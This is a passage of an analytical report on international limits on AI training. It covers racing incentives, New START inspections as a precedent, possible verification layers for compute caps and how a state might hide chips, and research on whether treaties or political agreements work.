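Finke considers a global project an unusual goal for any state, because the project could become more powerful than the states that founded it. If its rules required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out. The partners would also have to trust each other with the model's weights, which the United States is least willing to share with China.

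### Whether a race makes restraint irrational

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. An invented example with two governments shows how a shared danger changes the game. The middle column gives each government's gains from racing or pacing. The last column adds a catastrophe that would reduce each government's payoff by 100, with a 10% chance if one races and 12% if both do.

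| What they do | Without shared danger | With shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races | 10 for the racer, 0 for the other | 0 for the racer, −10 for the other |
| Both race | 4 each | −8 each |

Without the danger, racing is always better: 10 beats 6 if the rival paces, and 4 beats 0 if the rival races. With the danger, a government that is confident its rival will pace should pace too, because 6 beats 0. But if it expects its rival to race, it should race, because −8 beats −10. With these numbers, both results hold for any catastrophe that reduces each side's payoff by between 40 and 200.

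The argument for racing is strong against restraint by one country but much weaker against a joint agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Leaders also have to believe in the danger. Trump talks as if only the middle column mattered, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to stop. The value of winning is uncertain too. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI would turn into military dominance, and why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 10, each government would prefer to pace if its rival did, even with no risk of catastrophe.

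### Who would hold the power

A body that could stop the training of powerful AI would also be powerful. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Courts and elections could restrain an American regulator, but an international council would face fewer checks.

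Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could amend the terms by themselves, and the changes would bind every other member. A country such as France or India could object only by leaving, which would mean giving up its large AI clusters. The two powers could use the cap to preserve their lead, and their officials would also monitor researchers and approve other countries' training runs.

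Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is decades away, the council would get its powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. Admitting more countries would help, but each new member would also get a veto, including over emergency cuts to the cap. A fixed term like Finke's would limit the danger without adding vetoes, because the council would need its members' consent again after five years.

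## How limits on training could be verified, and what arms control teaches

Any agreement to limit training would depend on verification, which lets each party check that the others are complying. Verification has its longest record in nuclear arms control. Inspections under New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran for nine years but stopped almost six years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

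### What New START's inspectors could see

New START limited the US and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers each, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Twice a year, each side declared how many weapons it had and where they were. Every missile and bomber had a serial number. Each side notified the other when it moved one between declared sites, and at least 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. Neither was allowed to hide its weapons from the other's satellites.

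To check these declarations, each country could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at operating bases and eight at places such as storage depots and repair shops. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020) explains that at a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

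Inspectors checked missiles chosen at random, which made cheating risky enough that nobody had to count the whole arsenal. Suppose a country had secretly put an extra warhead on 10% of its missiles. One inspection would have had a 10% chance of finding an overloaded missile. Ten inspections would have had a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10), and thirty, or three years' worth, a 96% chance. A country with 400 missiles would have taken that risk to gain 40 warheads.

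The negotiators also gave up some accuracy to get a number they could check. A bomber counted as one warhead even if it could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers and inspectors would have found nothing to count. A compute threshold is a similar compromise, since inspectors can measure computation more easily than how dangerous a model is.

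Both countries used the system heavily. Each carried out all 18 of its allowed inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that they had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023. Together they were allowed 36 inspections a year, so 328 is about nine years' worth, and they must have used nearly all their inspections before the pandemic.

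### How the checks ended

The two countries agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. On 8 August 2022, the United States told Russia it intended to inspect a site. The next day Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, complaining that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States argued they were only for specific problems at specific sites. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, while promising to stay within the numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and later its notifications.

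It was hard for the United States to tell whether Russia had extra warheads, but inspections gave it something easier to check, which was whether Russia would let inspectors in. The United States knew within a day that Russia would not, but had no way to force Russia to admit them.

Without inspections, American estimates became vaguer but remained useful. The U.S. State Department (2025) could not certify in its January report that Russia was complying. It judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, had put it one warhead below the limit. The United States could still rely on satellites. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the Senate had required the government to certify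 every year that the satellites were good enough to monitor compliance.

Putin offered to keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired, but Trump called the treaty a "badly negotiated deal" and wanted a better one that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source saying there was no dialogue.

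### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers an explanation for why countries so seldom reach agreements like New START. States could save a lot of money by agreeing not to arm. But the paper concludes that an agreement has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side won't exploit what it sees. Inspectors with enough access to catch any cheating also learn where to attack, so often no level of inspection meets both requirements.

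Their model gives the minimum transparency. Leaving out the discount for delay, a state has no reason to cheat if:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves the two sides, which is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward and later take away. G is what a cheating state gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, the condition becomes 1 + 9τ ≥ 5, so monitors need at least a 44% chance of noticing an attempt.

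Suppose monitors would also learn how to win a war from any inspections that gave them more than a 60% chance of catching cheating. Any chance between 44% and 60% would then support an agreement. But if successful cheating were worth 80 instead of 60, monitors would need a 67% chance, and no level of inspection would work. This is a problem for limits on AI, because the governments that most fear superintelligence, and so most want an agreement, would also expect a cheat to gain the most. They would therefore need the most intrusive inspections.

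The model assumes that everyone finds out as soon as a cheat succeeds, which is reasonable for a nuclear test but not for an AI system that a government uses in secret. If success stayed hidden, the λ on the left-hand side would drop out, and monitors in the original example would need a 56% chance of detecting a cheat instead of 44%.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

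The theory explains less about when states reach agreements, since the technical trade-off can stay the same for years while leaders' interest in an agreement changes. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book addresses timing by arguing that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

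### Secrets in a data center

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted activity is small, quick or hard to distinguish from civilian work, and when it takes place close to other secrets. A large data center is easy to see, but the training inside it is quick, hard to distinguish from civilian work and close to other secrets. The same chips can train a model one day and run one for customers the next. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma of states that want to restrain a military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology.

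To prove that a training run stayed below a cap, a developer might have to show what its chips computed. That could reveal its algorithms or the model itself. Records from the same building could also expose customers' data or work for the armed forces. Disclosing the buildings and chips is much less risky than disclosing what runs on them. A rival gains little from knowing that a company has 100,000 chips in Texas, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

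Negotiators therefore need an equivalent of the covers on New START's warheads, something that lets an inspector check one fact and hides the rest.

### Six layers of checks

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six possible sets of checks, which they call layers. They break verification into four questions:

- Did the developer describe its declared work truthfully?
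- Does that work obey the rules?
- Are the declared clusters doing anything else?
- Are there any hidden clusters?

Someone trying to cheat will exploit whichever question is hardest to check, so a verification system is only about as good as its answer to that question. Each of the six layers is meant to address all four questions by itself, so that several together provide backup if one fails. All six are meant for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months.

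Security features inside the chips could reveal the most. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed log of the chip's work. The chip's manufacturer normally decides which software to approve, but could give that power to an inspectorate. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on data that each keeps hidden from the other, so an inspector could test a secret model and learn only whether it passed.

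Nvidia, Google and Huawei have all built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute used some of this technology to run safety tests confidentially in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging, but Anthropic was a willing partner, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could hack today's versions. Either China or America would also have to trust chips designed in the other country. More secure designs might require replacing the chips already in use.

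Finke mentions a stronger idea: the parties would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them could stop it by withholding a key. That would solve the enforcement problem New START never solved, but it would also let one government shut down another's economy in a quarrel. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Network taps would sit outside the chips and copy the data passing between them. Inspectors would use a small computer cluster that both sides had secured to compare the copies with what the developer had declared. Both sides would vet the taps before installation. Engineers could add some types of tap to existing data centers, but the best ones need new hardware next to the chips. Nobody yet has a reliable way to show from this traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work.

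Sensors that measure physical quantities such as electric power would give a cruder check. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a trusted cluster, estimate how much power all the declared work should have used, and compare that with the meter reading. Power meters are ordinary technology, but the calculations and the tamper-proof enclosures still need development. Measurement error is a serious weakness, because a 5% error in the estimate for a 100,000-chip cluster could hide the work of 5,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would reach the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about six days.

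The other three layers depend on people and could start much sooner. Whistleblower programmes would give staff a safe, confidential way to report violations to an inspectorate or another government. These programmes need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff and threatened their families.

Inspectors could also interview engineers and look for contradictions between their accounts, much as American inspectors question the staff of Chinese audit firms. Interviews have plenty of precedent, though they are less useful when people lie well. Better lie detectors might help, but governments could abuse them.

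Intelligence agencies would keep intercepting communications, recruiting sources and breaking into computers, as they do now. A government can do this without the other side's permission, but it may be unable to share the evidence without exposing its sources. Carnegie and Carson describe this as the disclosure dilemma.

### Access in place of technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think countries could soon verify many agreements, even though most of the methods they survey need years of research, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Without any new inventions, inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that no one removed any.

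This is true for counting chips but much less convincing for checking what the chips do. The extra access would give inspectors the secrets that the missing technology is supposed to protect, so political will alone doesn't remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

Two of the methods in the survey could lessen it. One is a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

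Another option is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections inside it and a slow one to the outside, fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the constant exchanges that training across many groups requires. For example, one full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, is two trillion bytes. Sending it over a connection that carries ten million bytes a second would take more than two days, and a training run can need thousands of updates. Compression would shorten this a lot, so the limit would have to be strict, but inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

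Scher and Thiergart also suggest using an AI system that both sides trust as the inspector. Unlike a human inspector, it could read everything, report only a verdict and then be erased. But finding a system that both Washington and Beijing would trust is difficult.

### One hidden cluster

Suppose a state declares a million advanced AI chips in its large clusters and hides another 10,000 in an unmarked building. The hidden chips and their cooling might use about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory. Construction might take about four months, the record time that Finke cites.

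Once the site is running, it performs 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second:

| Total computation | Time at the hidden site |
|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP (draft treaty's limit on further training) | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's cap on new models) | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 9½ months |

Nobody is likely to catch a three-day training run while it is happening. Inspectors would have to find the building during construction, or find it later, when a violation had probably already occurred. The next table gives rough estimates of what each layer could contribute.

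| Layer | What it could reveal | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | The location of chips that have a built-in location check | At once for those chips, never for others |
| Network taps | Nothing, since inspectors have not installed any there | Never |
| Power sensors | Nothing, for the same reason | Never |
| Whistleblowers | The site and its purpose | Months to years |
| Interviews | Engineers who can't account for their time | At the next interviews, if inspectors choose the right people |
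| Intelligence | Chip purchases, building work, electricity use, messages | Months to years |

The advanced technology is mostly useless for finding an undeclared site, because it monitors declared clusters. A leak by staff is a better hope. If 200 people know about the site from the start, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year, there is an even chance that somebody reports it within about four months, just as the building is finished. By the time the site reaches 10^26 FLOP, the chance that somebody has reported it is about 90%. If fear reduces each person's chance of reporting to 0.1% a year, this falls to about 20%.

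These figures are invented, and people's decisions to talk are not independent, but the figures still show why it helps to keep hidden clusters small. A cluster half the size takes twice as long to do the same work, which gives spies and whistleblowers more time to expose it. Verification can therefore be useful even if it only makes cheating much slower and more expensive. However, a smaller cluster also needs fewer people, so there are fewer who could reveal it.

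Detecting violations can depend heavily on luck. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the Gulf War, and the concealed work was exposed only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in a family dispute.

A tip would not settle the matter either, because the accused state could say that the building was a bank's data center and refuse a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation and moving on to a focused investigation, a temporary halt at particular clusters and partial penalties. But under the draft treaty discussed earlier, the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection on its own territory. The other country would then know about the refusal but not the reason for it, as the United States did in August 2022.

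### Where the chips came from

The chance of detecting the state's 10,000 hidden chips depends heavily on how it got them. If it took them from the million it had declared, 1% of the declared chips would be missing. An inspector who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one missing chip, so the first inspection would probably reveal the diversion.

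Checking serial numbers against a state's list would not reveal chips the state had never declared. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret buildings. Few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch. But the records would have to be extremely accurate, because the hidden chips are only 1% of the total and an honest government could easily lose track of that many through breakage, resale and smuggling. China's own chipmakers would also have to admit inspectors.

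Arms control offers a precedent for stationing monitors at chip factories. Under the first START treaty, the United States kept monitors outside a Russian missile plant at Votkinsk to count the missiles that came out. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of them called the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect. Monitors at a chip factory would have much more to inspect.

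### Many small sites, and training after the first run

A state could also spread its hidden chips over ten buildings with 1,000 each. Each building would use little more than a megawatt and look like an ordinary business. Training over long distances is slower, but methods are improving, and Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips could combine for a large run. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. That would bring many more businesses under inspection and put more secrets at risk, so the trade-off between transparency and security gets worse as training spreads out. Spreading out also creates a problem for the cheating state, because ten sites need more builders, technicians and guards than one.

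Developers spend a growing share of their computation on further training after the first large run, and this training is even harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, a common form of further training, a model produces many trial answers and the developer adjusts it according to how well they score. Producing these answers looks much like serving customers, so a developer could claim to be serving customers while training a model. Slow connections between groups of chips would not prevent this training, because the answers are mostly text, which takes little bandwidth to send.

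Inspectors would have to rerun a random sample of declared answers to see whether the declared model had really produced them for a customer. This is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results on different machines, though Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this. The hidden site would not need to disguise training as work for customers. It could start from a model that anyone can download and exceed the draft treaty's limit on further training in seven hours.

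Baker and colleagues don't think any system could prevent violations forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against what those models can do. This aim is more realistic than a permanent ban, and it suits a fixed-term agreement better than one meant to last for decades.

### Counting before there is a limit

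New START's inspections began 60 days after the treaty took effect. Its checks were lighter than those of the first START treaty and did not include monitors at factory gates, for example. The United States could accept lighter checks partly because it had spent 15 years counting Russian mobile missiles as they entered and left service.

No government is known to have a comparable count of a rival's AI chips. The United States and China could start exchanging such counts without agreeing on a cap, since the number of chips in a building reveals far less than what the chips are used for. Waiting would make verification harder, because chips that leave the factory before counting starts are the easiest to hide later.

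## Do treaties achieve more than political agreements?

Whether an agreement is legally binding is a poor guide to what it achieves. New START was a binding treaty, but Russia closed its sites to inspectors a day after the United States announced an inspection. The securities regulators' memorandum is not legally binding, yet its members use it thousands of times a year.

### The cases side by side

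The table covers arrangements that governments have already set up, and leaves out the proposals for limiting training.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Trigger | Deadline | Who holds the information | Protection of what is shared | Reward or penalty | Independent check | Observed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China AI channel | Political agreement | "SI incidents", undefined | None | Developers | None announced | None | None | None known |
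| British testing of American models | Voluntary agreements, plus a memorandum with the US | A new model nears release | None | Developers | Developer gets the findings | Free expert testing | The tests themselves | Regular, with a gap in 2026 |
| Paris Call | Political agreement | Serious cyber incident or loss of control | "Timely" | Developers | Sensitive findings stay private | None | None | None known |
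| EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU law | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | Developers | Trade secrets protected | Fines | AI Office can evaluate models | Some early private notices |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty | Effects on human rights | None | Companies, governments | National security exempt | None | National oversight bodies | None known |
| Nuclear accident convention | Treaty | Release that could matter abroad | "Forthwith" | Plant operators | State can mark details confidential | None | Foreign radiation monitors | Prompt after Fukushima, none in 2017 |
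| Nuclear operating reports | Voluntary exchange | Event with lessons for others | None | Regulators | Authorised users only | Access to others' reports | None | 65 reports in 2024 |
| Aviation Annex 13 | Treaty annex | Accident or serious incident | Final report within a year if possible | Airlines, manufacturers | Limits on using cockpit recordings | None for late reports | Foreign representatives join the inquiry | Reports on 57% of accidents, 2018–2023 |
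| International Health Regulations | Treaty | Yes to two of four questions | 24 hours after assessment | Clinics, laboratories | WHO limits publication | Travel bans often punish reporting | WHO can use other sources | Regular, but often late |
| Securities memorandum | Memorandum of understanding | A foreign regulator's request | None fixed | Banks, brokers | Use limited to the stated purpose | Suspension or expulsion | Members vet each applicant's laws | Over 5,500 requests a year |
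| Chinese audit inspections | Agreement between regulators | American inspectors' choice | Two years before delisting | Audit firms | Personal data can't be copied | Delisting | Inspectors see full files | Inspections since 2022 |
| New START | Treaty | Fixed schedule, weapons movements | Twice a year, or 48 hours for some notices | Armed forces | Covers hid warhead designs | Other side could stop complying | Inspections, satellites | 328 inspections, none after March 2020 |

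Half the arrangements in the table are binding, but some arrangements in each half are active and others are inactive. Domestic law distinguishes the active ones much better than binding status does. Members of the securities memorandum need statutes that let them obtain bank records, an American law threatened Chinese companies with delisting, and nuclear regulators can order every plant to report its failures. Governments have information to share when they can compel the companies that hold it to hand it over. No American federal law provides this power for the AI channel with China.

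Arrangements also work better when the party that wants information can seek it out. Securities regulators send requests, audit inspectors choose which files to review, and New START's inspectors picked which missile to see. Arrangements that rely on parties to report their own problems do worse, even when the reporting deadline is short.

Some cases don't fit these patterns. Britain's AI institute can't compel any developer, but developers have let it test their models for years because the tests are useful to them. The nuclear operating reports depend on countries coming forward, yet countries still submit dozens every year. In 2017 European laboratories could measure the ruthenium cloud, but nobody admitted to releasing it.

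The health regulations are weaker in practice than the table suggests. The main check on whether countries have prepared for outbreaks is a yearly self-assessment, which *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (2025) describes as open to manipulation. Outside evaluations are voluntary.

A dozen cases picked for their resemblance to AI can't show what causes what, so it is worth looking at larger samples.

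### What 224 studies found

There are more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers have measured the effects of very few. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered the existing evidence on treaties between more than two countries. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

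Because the studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, Hoffman and colleagues converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty estimated to cut pollution by 20%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, has a Z-statistic of 2, while one estimated to cut it by 2%, with a standard error of half a point, has a Z-statistic of 4. Z-statistics are therefore better for judging whether treaties had an effect than how large it was.

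Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. That result is suspect because nearly every country has joined the convention, so researchers have few non-members for comparison.

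Trade may stand out because a country that opens its market gets something back quickly, and its partners can close theirs if it cheats. Customs offices also record trade in detail, so the effects of a trade treaty are easier to detect than those of a security treaty. But governments may sign trade treaties with countries they already expect to trade with more. Broner, Martin and colleagues (2025) find that treaties are a leading indicator of trade between two countries, which fits either explanation.

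Hoffman and colleagues examined four features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement was associated with better results. They had planned to test enforcement before they had the results, which makes a chance finding less likely. However, their published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties, and shaming is hard to distinguish from transparency.

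Writing a penalty into a treaty is not enough to make it effective. Human rights treaties showed no measurable effect, even though almost half of human rights agreements contain formal punishment provisions, about the same share as economic agreements. A government loses little when a foreign government mistreats its own citizens, so it has little reason to spend money or use up goodwill to punish that government.

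Studies that measured a treaty's effects from signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from when the treaty took legal force found none. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, though governments may also sign when they are about to change anyway. Similarly, the discovery of outbreaks improved most around 2005, two years before the health regulations took effect. If most of a treaty's effect comes from negotiating it, a political agreement that gets the same attention from ministers could achieve about as much.

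The synthesis compares treaties with no treaty, not with political agreements, so it can't answer this question. Evidence on political agreements is thinner. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* examined, in four rich countries, the effects of a non-binding code on recruiting foreign health workers. Four years after the code's adoption, most interviewees said it had not significantly changed policy. By contrast, the odds of American enforcement against foreign companies roughly doubled after the securities memorandum. But the memorandum concerns finance, the one field where treaties also work, so the field may matter more than the agreement's legal form.

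### Treaties that ask little

The emphasis on enforcement seems inconsistent with how often states keep their commitments. In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states comply with most treaties without the threat of punishment. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, lack of money or staff, and social or economic change. They recommended technical help, openness and better ways of settling disputes.

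Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that governments choose which treaties to sign. They imagine a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at its concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply so well because they sign treaties that require little of them. Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

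They illustrate the problem with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to reduce them. Both gain from the cut, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the cut gets deeper. The victim can retaliate by raising its own tariffs. For a 5% cut, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. But even permanent retaliation can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, so the two countries have to forgo most of the possible gains.

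The history of arms control gives some support to the idea that states comply more readily with treaties that require little of them. The SALT II agreement of 1979 would have let each side's total of nuclear weapons rise by 50% to 70%, close to what both were planning. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required far more, and its members cheated far more. Two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and Japan broke the rules systematically.

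Rules on oil tankers show what enforcement can add. For more than two decades, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 negotiators switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater out of the oil tanks. An inspector can see whether a ship has them, and a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Governments could similarly require developers of AI agents to keep complete logs, since an inspector can check for logs before anything goes wrong.

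The selection argument has weaknesses. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so any estimate of depth is partly a guess. Downs and colleagues dismissed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as shallow, because most of the early cuts came before ratification. Its members have since phased out almost all of these chemicals, so a shallow treaty can lead to larger cuts later. The protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay out, however, which supports Downs and colleagues' view of enforcement. Putnam (2019) argues that scholars over-corrected when they stopped studying compliance, because they lost a way to see how law affects behaviour.

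Downs and colleagues also limit their claim to treaties that require states to cut back on something they want to keep doing, such as charging tariffs or building weapons. Not all cooperation requires this. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* (2022) describes problems as benign when states want the same thing and malign when their interests conflict. Sharing a warning about an AI agent running uncontrolled on servers in several countries is close to benign, because everyone wants it stopped. Capping training is a malign problem for any government that thinks it could win the AI race. A good record of exchanging warnings would therefore be weak evidence that the same governments would obey a cap.

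### Why governments leave promises non-binding

States have increasingly used informal agreements since the 1980s, according to Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker (2021). The usual explanation is that these agreements are quick, avoid ratification, attract less attention and are easy to change or drop. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis with one. However, informal promises are vaguer and easier to deny than those in treaties.

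This explanation fits the US-China AI channel very well, since Trump didn't need the Senate and each government could describe the deal in its own words. It fits the securities memorandum badly, because that document is public and detailed, and applicants often have to change their laws before they can join. Its members probably left it non-binding because a securities regulator usually has no authority to make treaties for its country.

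Another theory treats law as a matter of degree. Agreements vary in how binding and precise they are, and in how much power they give an outside body to interpret and apply them. Harder law makes promises more believable when cheating is tempting, but softer law is easier to agree on, intrudes less on sovereignty and leaves room to learn when the future is uncertain.

New START mostly fits this pattern. Cheating was tempting, and the treaty was binding and extremely precise. But the United States and Russia inspected each other and took disputes to a joint commission, rather than giving power to a court or an international inspectorate. The high stakes seem to have made them less willing to rely on outsiders. The Council of Europe convention combines a binding duty with vague terms and wide discretion, as expected from governments unsure how AI would develop. Although it is a treaty, it is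 softer than the securities memorandum by most of these measures.

States also weaken promises they could easily have strengthened, which the legal scholar Guzman calls puzzling. *International Soft Law*, by Guzman and Meyer, proposes that they do this to limit the combined loss to all parties if a promise is broken. A court makes a trader who breaks a contract compensate the victim, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation that nobody else gains.

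Suppose a breach does 10 units of harm to the victim, and the violator loses 2 units in reputation if the promise was political or 6 if it was a treaty. Ignoring whatever the violator gains, the two sides together lose 12 from a breach of the political promise and 16 from a breach of the treaty. If the chance of a breach of the political promise is 20%, their expected loss is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. The treaty is better for them only if it brings the chance below 2.4 ÷ 16, or 15%. This matters for the AI channel because neither government can be sure its own companies will tell it about incidents, so either could break a strict duty to warn by accident. A treaty would make such a breach more embarrassing but not much less likely.

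Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes an agreement's legal form from how much it requires and from its structure for monitoring and punishing breaches, both of which people often confuse with legal form. A commitment is either legally binding or not, and a weak clause in a treaty is still law. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was legally binding, but it wrote down nuclear cuts that the American and Russian presidents had already announced, and it had no inspections of its own.

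Two of the cases show that an agreement's legal form doesn't determine how much it requires or whether anyone checks compliance. The audit protocol with China can't be a treaty, because the American board that signed it is a non-profit corporation. It still required something Beijing had refused for more than a decade, and inspectors check the result. The nuclear accident convention is binding, but it requires only that members send a prompt message, and no inspector checks whether they do. Treaties aren't always slow to draft. Experts drafted this one in four weeks, partly because it requires so little.

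### From promise to law, and back

Vabulas and Snidal (2011) argue that informal bodies matter in their own right, though they also consider the view, often put forward by supporters of political agreements, that such agreements are a step towards law. States use some informal bodies alongside formal organisations when they are unsure what other states want, and use others instead of formal organisations when they prefer speed, ambiguity or weak enforcement.

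Some voluntary commitments later became binding. The UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights was not binding when governments adopted it in 1948, but two binding covenants followed in 1966. After Chernobyl, a treaty replaced the guidelines on reporting radioactive releases, which might otherwise have stayed voluntary. Similarly, SARS helped advance the health regulations, and the Luckin Coffee fraud helped advance American law on Chinese auditors. In all these cases, a disaster or scandal created the pressure. Having a draft ready probably helped governments act before the pressure faded.

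The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to a channel, a declaration and several task forces. Nobody died in these incidents, so they may have been too mild to push governments further. Political agreements also do not always become binding. Britain did not carry out its plan to make its testing agreements compulsory, and the securities memorandum has stayed non-binding for 24 years because its members have had little need for a binding agreement.

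In trade, the treaty came first and strong enforcement came later. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they created the World Trade Organization, whose rulings stood unless every member rejected them. Downs and colleagues see this as evidence that deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Cooperation on aviation also began with a treaty, in 1944, and detailed rules on accident investigation followed seven years later.

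Informal promises can also replace a legally binding treaty. After New START expired in February 2026, only an offer to keep to its limits and a reported handshake agreement remained.

### Binding, demanding and checkable

A commitment can be legally binding without being demanding or verifiable, and real agreements exist with every combination of these three properties.

| Binding | Demanding | Checkable | Example | What happened |
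|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | INF Treaty (1987), which banned a class of missiles | Both sides destroyed the missiles by 1991, and the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Yes | No | Yes | SALT interim agreement (1972) | Land-based missile launchers stayed near existing numbers |
| Yes | No | No | Council of Europe AI convention, on sharing information | No known warnings |
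| No | Yes | Yes | Audit protocol with China (2022) | Inspectors got full access |
| No | Yes | No | American and Soviet pledges of 1991 on short-range nuclear weapons | Both withdrew thousands, but nobody could confirm Moscow's figures |
| No | No | Yes | G7 questionnaire for AI companies | Twenty organisations answered in the first round |
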